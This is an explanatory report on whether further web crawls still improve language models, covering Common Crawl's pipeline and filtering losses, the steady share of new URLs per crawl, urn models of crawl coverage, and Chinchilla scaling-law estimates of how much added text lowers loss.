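# Does crawling more of the web still improve language models once most of it has been collected?

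## What do developers get from a web crawl, and what would diminishing value mean?

A large language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. It learns this mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, by predicting each of trillions of words from those before it. Most of those words come from public websites, where programs called crawlers collect them by automatically fetching pages and following their links to others. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many other developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. After that many years of collecting, another crawl may well improve a model less than the early ones did, though how much less depends on how one measures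 the benefit.

Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Shankar's *Dataset Design for Large Language Models* puts the average English token at about three quarters of a word, so two trillion tokens are roughly 1.5 trillion words. Given "The cat sat on the", a model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In Shankar's illustration, "mat" gets 12%, "floor" 8% and "table" 5%. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. If the next token is "mat", it contributes −ln 0.12, or about 2.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A better model that gave "mat" 24% would score 1.43. Developers measure loss on text the model has not seen, because a model can lower its loss on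 familiar text by memorising it.

### From web page to training set

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers the kind of data that only search companies had. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, it publishes a snapshot of the web, called a crawl, about once a month, and more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from filtered versions of its data. Its crawler, CCBot, ranks the addresses it has discovered, largely by how close their sites are to the core of the web's link network, and fetches the highest-ranked ones. It obeys robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists what crawlers should not fetch. The June 2026 crawl ran for a little over two weeks and collected 2.10 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

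Little of what a crawl returns is prose. In that June crawl, the compressed files with the complete server responses take up 82.68 tebibytes, and the files with only the plain text take up 5.69. Even the plain text includes a lot of menus and other boilerplate. Shankar shows a 1990 New York Times piece on antiques markets. In Common Crawl's own text version, the article sits beneath a site index and login links, while a stricter extraction tool returns little but the article. The number of tokens attributed to a crawl therefore depends a great deal on the extraction tool. For Portuguese pages, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens per crawl from naive extraction and 45 billion from a stricter tool. Even tools that both work well can give different totals. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran two such tools over the same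 13 crawls and, after filtering and deduplication, had 994 billion tokens from one and 1,380 billion from the other.

Next, a small classifier predicts each page's language. About 40% of documents in Common Crawl count as English under the threshold described in *FineWeb2* (2025), so developers building an English dataset drop the other 60% at this step, regardless of quality.

Developers then apply rules of thumb about what text looks like, discarding pages that are very short, repetitive or mostly symbols. One of Shankar's examples is a gallery page that reads "photo No. 1 photo No. 2" and so on past 80. But a rule that requires a high share of alphabetic characters also discards pages full of formulas. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional rule set with a version they had loosened to protect technical text. From the same 39.1 billion documents, the conventional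 rules kept 12.7 billion and the loosened ones kept 34.2 billion.

Deduplication removes the many copies in crawled data, which come from mirrors, aggregators, templates, and later crawls of the same page. To find exact copies, a program can compute a short fingerprint of each document and drop any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. Near copies are harder to detect. A common method, MinHash, gives each document a set of numbers derived from its short word sequences, such that the chance of two documents agreeing on any one number equals their similarity *s*. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report describes a set-up with 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, which treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in any group. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% for documents that are 75% similar and 98.8% for documents that are 85% similar. Whether a page counts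 as new therefore depends on the threshold the developer chooses.

Quality filtering removes the largest share of the remaining text. For DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a public project for comparing training datasets, Shankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 200,000 examples of the text they wanted, mainly questions and instructions with clear answers, and 200,000 random web pages. They kept the top-scoring tenth of documents. This included a forum question about a backup disk that had become read-only but not a catalogue of vintage fishing lures, and Shankar says nobody knows exactly why. Sixteen of the project's authors also labelled about 500 documents by hand. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average, and classifiers that matched their judgement better did not produce better training data. In this field, "high quality" means little more than text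 that raised test scores when someone trained a model on it.

Last, developers mix the filtered web text with other sources: code, academic papers, books, encyclopedias and, for those who can pay, text licensed from publishers. Su and colleagues used 73% web crawl and 27% code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on 76% web pages, nearly 14% academic PDFs, about 7% code, and small amounts of mathematics and Wikipedia. Its developers used 4.51 trillion of their 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, but went through their 137 billion tokens of code about three times, for a total of 409 billion.

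### How much survives

The DCLM project reduced 240 trillion tokens of text extracted from Common Crawl to a dataset of 3.8 trillion. By Shankar's count, about 1.4% of the original documents remained. These still included duplicates, because the team had split the collection into 100 parts to make the job manageable and removed duplicates only within each part. Su and colleagues later estimated that only about 1.0 trillion of the 3.8 trillion tokens were unique, or 0.4% of the starting pool. Shankar concedes the point and says the team had not known.

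The 240 trillion figure counts a page 20 times if Common Crawl fetched it in 20 different months, and counts its menus each time too. It also includes pages in every language other than English. It therefore doesn't measure the size of the web, and the missing 236 trillion shouldn't be treated as a reserve of text that better filters could recover. The filters did remove some useful text, but the totals alone don't show how much.

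*Olmo 3* gives document counts for a similar pipeline step by step:

| What the step removed | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Spam, malformed pages, other languages | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Near copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Long repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |

How much each filter removes depends on the order in which the filters run. Here the rules and the language filter run first and remove 85% of the data. Li and colleagues removed exact copies before applying their rules, and that step alone cut 184.9 billion English documents to 41.4 billion. The order matters because many pages are both junk and copies of other junk, so whichever filter runs first removes them.

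### Four meanings of marginal value

The marginal value of crawling is what one more unit of it adds. People use the phrase for at least four different things.

One measure of a crawl's value is the amount of new text per page fetched. For example, after a crawler fetches two billion pages, the developer can remove the text it already has and count the remaining tokens. This measure describes the web and the crawler, and developers can calculate it without training a model.

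Another is the fall in loss per unique token. Here the new text is given, and the issue is how much better the model predicts after training on it. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. The two quantities multiply. With *n* for pages fetched, *U* for unique tokens and *L* for loss, the gain per page is

$$-\frac{dL}{dn} = \left(-\frac{dL}{dU}\right)\cdot\frac{dU}{dn}$$

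If a page yields half as much new text as it used to, and each new token lowers the loss by only a third as much as before, the page is worth a sixth of what it was. An estimate of the page's value based on only one of these factors can be far off.

That formula assumes that the developer trains on all the new text. Many developers don't, but a larger crawl can still help them by giving them more text to choose from. Suppose a training run has room for one trillion tokens and the pool holds ten trillion. The developer keeps the best tenth. If the pool grows to 20 trillion tokens of the same kind, the developer can keep the best twentieth, which gives a better training set of the same size. This works only to the extent that the classifier can distinguish better text from worse among the text it scores highest.

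Finally, a page can hold knowledge found nowhere else, such as the manual for an obscure machine or the minutes of a town council. Such pages barely affect average loss. If a model's loss on a 1,000-token page fell from 3 nats per token to zero, the average over a test sample of a trillion tokens would fall by three billionths of a nat. But someone who asked the model about that machine would notice the difference at once. Li and colleagues make a related complaint that filtering datasets by a single quality score pushes out rarely covered knowledge while test results improve.

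### Diminishing returns, saturation and the total

The marginal value of a crawl is what it adds to the text a developer already has, and it can be small even when the total value of the collection is large. Suppose a developer's first crawl brings 1,000 billion new tokens, the second 500 billion, the third 333 billion, and the *n*th 1,000/*n* billion. The hundredth crawl then brings 10 billion, or 0.2% of the roughly 5,190 billion tokens the developer has by that point. The developer would lose little text by skipping that crawl, even though it would have no web text to train on if it lost the whole collection.

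These numbers show diminishing returns, where each crawl adds less than the one before, but not saturation, where additions stop helping. The total in this example keeps growing without limit, although adding another 1,000 billion tokens would take more than 170 further crawls. If each crawl instead brought exactly half as many new tokens as the previous one, the total would never pass 2,000 billion. The eleventh crawl would add less than one billion, and the developer would have reached saturation for practical purposes. The two cases start out much alike. The second crawl brings 500 billion new tokens in both, and the third brings 333 billion in the first case and 250 billion in the second. A falling yield alone therefore doesn't show whether the total will keep growing or level off.

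The four kinds of value need not decline together. New text per page could level off at a small, constant amount of news, while that text lowers the loss by less and less. A crawl could do almost nothing to lower average loss and still contain the only description of something that happened last week.

### Coverage of what?

Developers can't tell whether they already hold "most of the web" without first defining the whole web. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web its archive covers, and Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Servers now generate most pages on request, in versions that vary with the visitor's cookies, country and search terms, so the number of possible pages has no limit. In the same thread, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, called the web "fractally infinite"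 and warned that crawlers which go deeper without care fall into endless pools of unhelpful content. Because any crawl covers a negligible share of an infinite web, a usable measure has to count pages, or text, that somebody might want.

A crawl can cover a large share of websites but only a small share of their pages, because a domain counts as reached once the crawler has collected one page from it. The June 2026 crawl reached 33.6 million registered domains, with an average of about 62 pages per domain. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the crawler generally takes only a subset of each site.

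A crawl also covers some languages and kinds of site better than others. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, describes Common Crawl as favouring much-linked domains and leaning heavily toward English, and says that Facebook and the New York Times block it from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl accepts part of this criticism, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit addresses for it to visit. Coverage also varies by file type. For academic PDFs, the *Olmo 3* team ran a separate crawler over academic sites and paper repositories instead of relying on Common Crawl, and collected 238 million unique documents. A developer could therefore hold nearly all the useful English text on popular websites and still have very little Yoruba, or few engineering theses.

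This question concerns developers who already have roughly the hundred or so snapshots that these pipelines start from, cleaned and deduplicated. Another broad crawl could add new text, lower loss, allow better selection or supply knowledge that the collection lacks. The relevant comparison is with a model of the same size, trained with the same computing power on text already in hand, because developers who skip a crawl still train models. Developers who say they must keep crawling broadly are claiming that the new crawl would make a difference in this comparison, and the importance of web text as a whole does not establish that.

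## How much of each new crawl is new text?

About three in ten pages in a new Common Crawl snapshot come from URLs that its crawler has never visited. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 767.9 million new URLs among 2.20 billion pages, or 35%. The announcements for 13 other crawls since July 2025 give shares between 23% and 38%.

| Crawl | Pages (billions) | New URLs (millions) | New share |
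|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.42 | 763 | 32% |
| September 2025 | 2.39 | 801 | 34% |
| October 2025 | 2.61 | 747 | 29% |
| November 2025 | 2.29 | 636 | 28% |
| December 2025 | 2.16 | 783 | 36% |
| February 2026 | 2.10 | 626 | 30% |
| April 2026 | 2.19 | 660.5 | 30% |
| May 2026 | 2.16 | 668 | 31% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 | 479 | 23% |
| July 2026 | 2.14 | 603 | 28% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 | 700 | 33% |
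| September 2026 | 2.17 | 587.2 | 27% |
| October 2026 | 2.16 | 830.1 | 38% |
| November 2026 | 2.20 | 767.9 | 35% |

The share of pages with new addresses varies from month to month, but it isn't falling. It was 31.0% across the first seven crawls in the table and 30.8% across the last seven. In the February 2025 crawl it was about 38%, according to rounded figures that Allison quoted on the mailing list. The supply of new addresses doesn't depend on reaching more and more sites, since the number of registered domains per crawl fell from 39 million to 34.2 million over the period in the table.

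This steadiness is partly a result of how Common Crawl runs its crawler. The crawler estimates how quickly each page changes and gradually reduces its visits to pages that rarely change, which leaves more room for newly discovered pages, as Common Crawl (2026) explains in a post on measuring coverage. If staff set it to revisit old pages even less, the share of new pages would rise even if the web stayed the same. Staff also add addresses by hand. For the July 2026 crawl, they added millions of possible addresses for llms.txt, a file that some sites provide for language models, to the crawler's starting list. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports 6.56 million attempts to fetch these files, so they made up at most about 1% of that month's new URLs.

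### Why a new address need not mean new text

The same text often appears at several addresses, and many addresses hold hardly any text. The best numbers on this come from the German Academic Web, an archive of the websites of about 150 German universities and similar institutions, crawled roughly twice a year since 2012. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 26 of these crawls into a text dataset, starting with 1.88 billion captures of HTML pages. In 58% of them, the extraction tool failed or found no more than 300 characters. The other 786 million captures contained only 111 million different texts.

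Most of that reduction probably comes from fetching the same unchanged pages in crawl after crawl, which a count of new URLs already excludes. But single crawls also contain duplicates. When a text appeared in a crawl, it appeared there more than once 31% of the time, because the crawler fetched one address repeatedly or found the same text at different addresses.

Another method ignores addresses and compares the files themselves. Common Crawl computes a fingerprint, or digest, of everything it fetches. It notes that the overlap in digests between two monthly crawls is about as small as the 1% error in its estimates. Some pages with new digests do have new text, since the crawler favours pages that change. But a new timestamp or a different advert also changes the digest, even if the article stays the same.

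The problem is easier to see in PDFs, which have no adverts or menus. Idahl and colleagues found 15.0 million PDF files in the archive that differed in at least one byte. They extracted usable text from 13.0 million of these and found 10.6 million different texts. The other 2.4 million files had exactly the same words as another file, even though their bytes differed.

Counting new URLs can also underestimate the amount of new text, because an old address can have new text. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues refetched the addresses of 10,000 archived HTML records. Weighted to represent the whole collection, about 29% still returned usable text. About a third of those closely matched the archived version, with an overlap of at least 0.8 in five-word sequences. Some of the rest may be redirects or error messages, but pages such as course lists and staff profiles are often rewritten at the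 same address. Refetching a long document can also recover text that earlier crawls lost, even if the document hasn't changed, because Common Crawl cut off each file at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and now allows 5.

The share of new text could therefore be higher or lower than 31%, but the figure shows that the crawler isn't running out of addresses.

### A model of repeated crawling

A simple probability model gives a plausible explanation for why the share of new pages holds steady after more than a hundred crawls. In the model, there are *N* addresses that the crawler could fetch. Each crawl fetches a fraction *c* of them at random, which is its coverage. Before the next crawl, a fraction *α* of the addresses survive, and new ones replace the rest.

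*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) uses this model to estimate coverage without knowing the web's size. An address from one crawl still exists *k* rounds later with probability *α*ᵏ, and the crawler then draws it with probability *c*, so the two crawls should share a fraction *cα*ᵏ of their addresses. Plotted against *k* on a logarithmic scale, this fraction forms a straight line. Its slope gives the survival rate *α*, and its height at *k* = 0 gives the coverage *c*, since two independent random samples of, say, 46% of the same urn would share 46% of their addresses.

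The line closely fits data from 15 crawls of the German Academic Web from 2013 to 2021 (R² = 0.95), most of which stopped after about 100 million records. The estimated coverage is 46% of what the crawler could have reached from its starting points under its own rules, not of everything German universities have written. Estimated survival is 73% per year, so half of the addresses disappear in about 2.2 years.

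The estimate could easily be too high, because a real crawler doesn't draw pages at random. It finds well-linked pages repeatedly, which increases the overlap between crawls and makes coverage look higher than it is. Early estimates of the size of the web had the same weakness. Paris and colleagues recount that when statisticians reanalysed a 1998 estimate and allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, they got a figure about 2.5 times as large.

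Three engineers at Common Crawl then extended the model to the number of new addresses per crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, track *ρ*, the fraction of the urn that some earlier crawl has already fetched. Each crawl adds a fraction *c* of the part not yet seen, and then a fraction *α* of all the seen addresses survives:

$$\rho_{t+1} = \alpha\,\bigl(\rho_t + c\,(1-\rho_t)\bigr)$$

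After enough rounds, *ρ* stops changing. Because the crawl is a random draw, the share of new addresses in it equals the unseen share of the urn, 1 − *ρ*. Solving for the steady state gives

$$\nu = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha(1-c)}$$

Suppose 90% of addresses survive each round, new ones replace the rest, and the crawler fetches a random half of all addresses. The first crawl is entirely new, the second is 55% new, the third 35% and the fourth 26%. The share then settles at 18%. The total number of addresses collected keeps growing, at a constant rate after the first few crawls, although someone who saw only the first four might conclude that the web was nearly used up.

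The formula also shows why Common Crawl's 31% is hard to interpret. If the crawler in this example fetched only a tenth of the urn each time, its crawls would settle at 53% new pages instead of 18%, even with the same web and turnover. A high share of new pages can mean that the web changes quickly or that the crawler takes a small sample of it, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

A single urn is too simple a model. Paris and colleagues got lower values for both *α* and *c* when they fitted it to the discovery curve, which is the running total of different addresses, than when they fitted it to the overlaps between pairs of crawls. Long-lived pages make up most of the overlaps, whereas most discoveries are short-lived pages. So they split the urn into a core that never disappears and that every crawl fetches, and a shell that turns over. The core is new only in the first crawl,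 so every later discovery comes from the shell.

They applied this version to 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. Both fits then gave a core of about 40% of domains, with a coverage of about 78%. The fits still disagreed somewhat about coverage in the shell, which suggests that the shell mixes more and less durable sites. The 78% doesn't measure how much of the web Common Crawl has, because the urn contains only domains that the crawler's ranking and limits make eligible. Counting domains also misses new pages on sites already in the core, such as a newspaper that stays there for years while publishing hundreds of new pages a day.

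### The German academic web as a test

The only fit for individual addresses is again the one to the German Academic Web. In that fit, the core is 6% of the urn, and the shell has *α* = 0.62 and *c* = 0.51. Putting these values into the formula gives 0.38 / (1 − 0.62 × 0.49), so 55% of the shell pages in each crawl are new. Because the crawler always fetches the core, the core makes up 11% of each crawl. New pages are therefore 49% of the whole crawl.

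That calculation treats 0.62 as the survival rate from one half-yearly crawl to the next. At that rate, two crawls four years apart would share only 7% of their addresses, but the earlier fit to much the same archive gives 13%.

The figure of 0.62 is much more likely to be the survival rate per year, because the two fits then agree at 13%. That yearly rate means 79% survival per half-year, so 35% of the shell and 31% of the whole crawl are new. Common Crawl's figure is also 31%, but this is a coincidence, since the two crawlers sample different sites at different intervals.

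On the yearly reading, a developer who keeps every crawl has many more of the current addresses than one who has only the latest. A single crawl contains about 54% of the addresses that exist when it is made. Earlier crawls missed 35% of those addresses, and the new crawl picks up about half of the missing ones, so the full archive covers about 84%. If crawling then stopped, that share would fall to about 54% after one year and 36% after two, as new pages replaced old ones. The developer would still have all the text already collected, but less and less of what was online.

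Real pages vary more than a division into core and shell suggests. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues could still download something from the addresses of 19% of the HTML records in the February 2013 crawl. If 27% of addresses disappeared every year, just over 1% would be left by then. The core-and-shell version predicts about 11%, which is still too low. However, some of the surviving addresses may now lead to a different page.

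The measured share of new material in a crawl ranges from 8% to 82% when text is compared rather than web addresses. The highest figure is for CLASSLA-web 2.0, a collection of web text in South Slavic languages.

| Collection | What counts as new | Compared with | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, July 2025 to November 2026 | Address | All earlier crawls | 31% of pages |
| German Academic Web, HTML, June 2025 | Exact text | All earlier crawls | 40.5% of tokens |
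| German Academic Web, PDF, June 2025 | Exact text | All earlier crawls | 8.3% of tokens |
| CLASSLA-web 2.0 | Text | The previous version | 82% of texts |

Much of the gap comes from what each team compared its crawl with. A text counts as new in CLASSLA-web 2.0 if one earlier collection lacked it, and that collection may have missed a page that already existed. Under the first fit to the German Academic Web, two crawls made two years apart would share only 25% of their addresses (0.46 × 0.73²). So 75% of the later crawl would look new compared with the earlier one alone, even if the web had not grown unusually fast. A developer with a hundred earlier crawls would find far fewer new texts in the same crawl.

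The two German figures differ because people edit web pages but rarely change PDFs. Exact matching also counts a page as new if a single word has changed, which raises the HTML figure. The June 2025 crawl added 3.4 billion tokens from HTML and 1.3 billion from PDFs, together about a fifth of all the text in the crawl.

Even the PDF figure may be too high. Idahl and colleagues extracted text from the PDFs with optical character recognition, and when they reran it on byte-identical files, the output matched the stored text only 36% of the time. Two slightly different files with the same words could therefore count as two texts. Documents flagged for severe repetition, often a sign of failed recognition, also account for 48% of the PDF tokens.

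The same archive had much higher shares in February 2013, at 92.4% for HTML and 49.4% for PDFs, because it had only begun in October 2012 and had little to compare a new crawl with. Some of the fall since then reflects changes in the crawling. The first coverage study found that coverage rose between 2013 and 2021, and in the urn model higher coverage means fewer new pages per crawl. The operators also stopped crawling some hosts, including document repositories and e-learning systems. These changes make the decline an imperfect measure of whether universities are publishing less new material.

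Successive crawls find fewer new durable, well-linked pages, because a crawler finds most of these early. But as long as people keep publishing and rewriting pages, each crawl will bring some text that didn't exist during the earlier ones, no matter how many came before.

### What more crawls of the same kind would miss

Common Crawl misses some text no matter how often it crawls. In the thread started by Allison, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, called each crawl a sample that is "by no means comprehensive". Henry Thompson pointed out that the crawler stores only the server's first response, while many modern pages load their contents through dozens or hundreds of further requests made by scripts. The crawler never gets text loaded this way, even if it visits the page every month. Some servers also refuse the crawler's requests. *Web Crawl Refusals* found explicit refusals at at least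 1.68% of the sites in one snapshot.

The German archive gives an idea of how much a differently designed crawler can find. Its crawler starts from university home pages and follows links outward within those sites, while Common Crawl ranks addresses across the whole web. Idahl and colleagues compared the archive's German documents with three large German datasets, two of which come from Common Crawl. Using the same MinHash settings as Hugging Face's FineWeb, they found that 88% of the documents had no likely near-copy in any of the three. Only 6% of the German web pages had an address in the German part of FineWeb2, which draws on almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots.

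The difference is largest for academic writing. The German part of the archive has 87.6 billion tokens in documents that a classifier labelled as academic research. The German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs (a Common Crawl dataset of PDFs) have 64.9 billion such tokens combined, although together they are almost five times as large as the German part of the archive.

These comparisons overstate how much text Common Crawl has never fetched. FineWeb2 is a filtered dataset, so a page missing from it may have been crawled and then filtered out. The archive's lead in academic text also depends on how strictly German text is identified. Requiring the language classifier to be at least 0.5 confident cuts the archive's academic and scientific web text from 53.8 billion tokens to 26.1 billion, slightly less than the 27.4 billion in FineWeb2. Ten domains supply 36% of all the HTML tokens, so a few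 large sites account for much of the extra text. Idahl and colleagues didn't train a model on this text, so their work doesn't show whether any of it improves one.

Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by filtering alone, because the two collections share so few addresses. A developer who already has every Common Crawl snapshot would probably find more new academic German in one deep crawl of university sites than in the next several broad crawls, because most of the new pages in those broad crawls will come from the same changing part of the web as before.

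## How much does a model improve when unique text is added?

Doubling a training set from one trillion to two trillion unique tokens lowers a model's loss by about 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token, according to the best-known formula relating loss to the amount of training text. Going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion lowers it by only 0.007 to 0.015. Crawlers will keep finding new text, but each addition improves the average prediction less. How much less depends on the formula's coefficients, which researchers have corrected since 2022, and on whether the formula still holds for that much text.

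### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the formula from experiments with over 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, and they read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the loss is

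$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite text. It is above zero because nobody can predict every next word. For example, both "mat" and "floor" could reasonably follow "The cat sat on the". The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having seen too little text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. The researchers chose them and *E* to make the formula match the losses they had measured. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test its conclusions.

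Differentiating with respect to *D* gives the value of one more token:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta+1}}$$

The improvement from each added token shrinks from the first token onwards but is never zero. A token added to 15 trillion improves the model 1/32 as much as one added to one trillion if *β* is 0.28, and about 1/40 as much if *β* is 0.37.

### How far the answer depends on the fit

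Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce these values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and left out five with unusually high losses. The 2022 coefficients fit the other 240 poorly, for two reasons. The 2022 paper had rounded *β* to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source file, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed.

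The refit has *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. It implies that about 20 training tokens per parameter is best, which matches the 2022 team's other two methods and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. The 2022 coefficients had implied about 70. The team's advice on how to divide computing power between parameters and tokens was sound, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds under various perturbations of the analysis.

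*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a filtered Common Crawl dataset, with *α* and *β* set equal. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted it to the Chinchilla runs with both exponents fixed at one third. As a check, the table applies each set of coefficients to the same two doublings, with losses in nats per token.

| Coefficients | *β* | Loss from limited text at 15 trillion tokens | Gain from 1 to 2 trillion | Gain from 15 to 30 trillion |
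|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 0.3333 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.009 |

The top row is wrong because of the rounding, and the second comes from the fit that stopped early. In the remaining rows, the second doubling lowers the loss by 0.007 to 0.009 nats. The third column shows that, under the refit, even unlimited additional text of the same kind would lower the loss by only 0.032 nats for a developer with 15 trillion tokens.

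Fits to the same experiments can differ this much because they have different values for the floor, *E*. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the unrounded 2022 coefficients predict a loss of 2.160 and the refit predicts 2.175, so the two fits are hard to tell apart in the range of the experiments. But the 2022 fit has a lower *E* (1.69, compared with 1.82 in the refit) and attributes more of the loss to a shortage of text (0.30 nats, compared with 0.20), so it predicts that further text can lower the loss by more.

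All of these figures for 15 trillion tokens are also extrapolations, to 30 times as much text as the largest of the 2022 experiments used. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the fitted values usually shift with the range of experiments included. The fitted values also depend on the text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) cites three published results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.450 on DeepSeek's early dataset, 0.524 on its later one and 0.578 on a public dataset. A single value of *β* for "web text" is therefore only a rough guide.

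For a developer with a large archive, a year of new crawls would lower the loss very little. The 13 crawls that Su and colleagues processed averaged between 76 and 106 billion tokens each after filtering and deduplication. If a developer with 15 trillion tokens adds 100 billion new ones every month for a year, the loss falls by 0.0009 nats under the refit and 0.0016 under the unrounded 2022 coefficients. A model that gave "mat" a probability of 12% would then give it 12.01% or 12.02%. Real crawls would probably lower the loss less, because a developer with an archive that large already has much of the text they return.

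### New text also uses computing power

These small gains come partly from extra training. In the formula, a larger *D* means both more text and more training, which takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations in total. A developer could therefore get part of the gain by training longer on text it already has.

A developer with a fixed budget of *C* operations faces a different trade-off. It can only train on more tokens by making the model smaller, because *N* = *C*/6*D*. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

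$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

When a fixed compute budget is split optimally between model size and text, training on one more token gains nothing, because the improvement from the text equals the loss from shrinking the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, 15 trillion tokens suit a model with 750 billion parameters, which takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer with a smaller compute budget has enough text by this standard, but might still want more to select from. A developer with a larger one is data-constrained, meaning that unique text limits the result.

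Many developers knowingly use far more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to the refit, having so few parameters adds 0.17 nats to such a model's loss, and the limited text adds 0.03. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.037 nats, and doubling the text would lower it by 0.007 for the same increase in training operations, so text is far from being the main constraint on models like this.

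### Why the gains shrink without stopping

The formula describes diminishing returns but doesn't explain them. One explanation is that text contains a few facts and patterns that come up constantly and an enormous number that come up rarely. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked this out for about the simplest learner possible, a program that remembers every item it has seen and fails on every item it hasn't. If item *i* comes up with probability *θᵢ*, the expected error after *n* examples is the chance that the next item is new:

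$$\varepsilon_n = \sum_i \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n$$

Suppose that every web page involves one fact. There are five facts that each come up on one page in ten, 25 that each come up on one page in 100, 125 that each come up on one page in 1,000, and so on. Each group has five times as many facts as the one before, and each of its facts is ten times rarer. Hutter's formula then gives:

| Pages read | Chance that the next page has an unfamiliar fact | Different facts met so far |
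|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 230 |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 1,160 |
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 5,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 29,000 |

Each tenfold increase in pages halves the error, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, close to the values of *β* for language models. There is always a rarer group of facts left to learn. Between 100,000 and a million pages, the error falls by only two percentage points, but the number of facts encountered grows fivefold. Most of the new facts come up so rarely that they hardly affect the average.

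More generally, if the frequency of the *i*th most common item is proportional to *i*^−(*a*+1), the error falls in proportion to *n*^−*a*/(1+*a*). The error keeps falling this way only if the tail of rare items never ends. With a finite number *m* of equally common items, the error would be about *e*^(−*n*/*m*), and the learner would soon saturate. Language seems likely to have a very long tail, since people keep writing about new people, products and events.

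Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same idea to skills. They suppose that a model learns indivisible pieces called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful, and that learning each one takes a minimum number of examples, *τ*. If the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law, a model trained on *D* examples learns a number of quanta proportional to (*D*/*τ*)^(1/(1+*α*)), and its loss falls towards its floor with the same exponent as in Hutter's model. Because of this threshold, one new page on an obscure subject may teach a model nothing until the crawler finds several more.

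In one test, small networks were trained on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of open language models, where a few tokens became predictable abruptly at a certain model size but most improved at several sizes. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives another reason for sudden gains. A learner can memorise facts one by one, but it can infer a grammatical rule only after seeing enough examples to tell a real correlation from chance.

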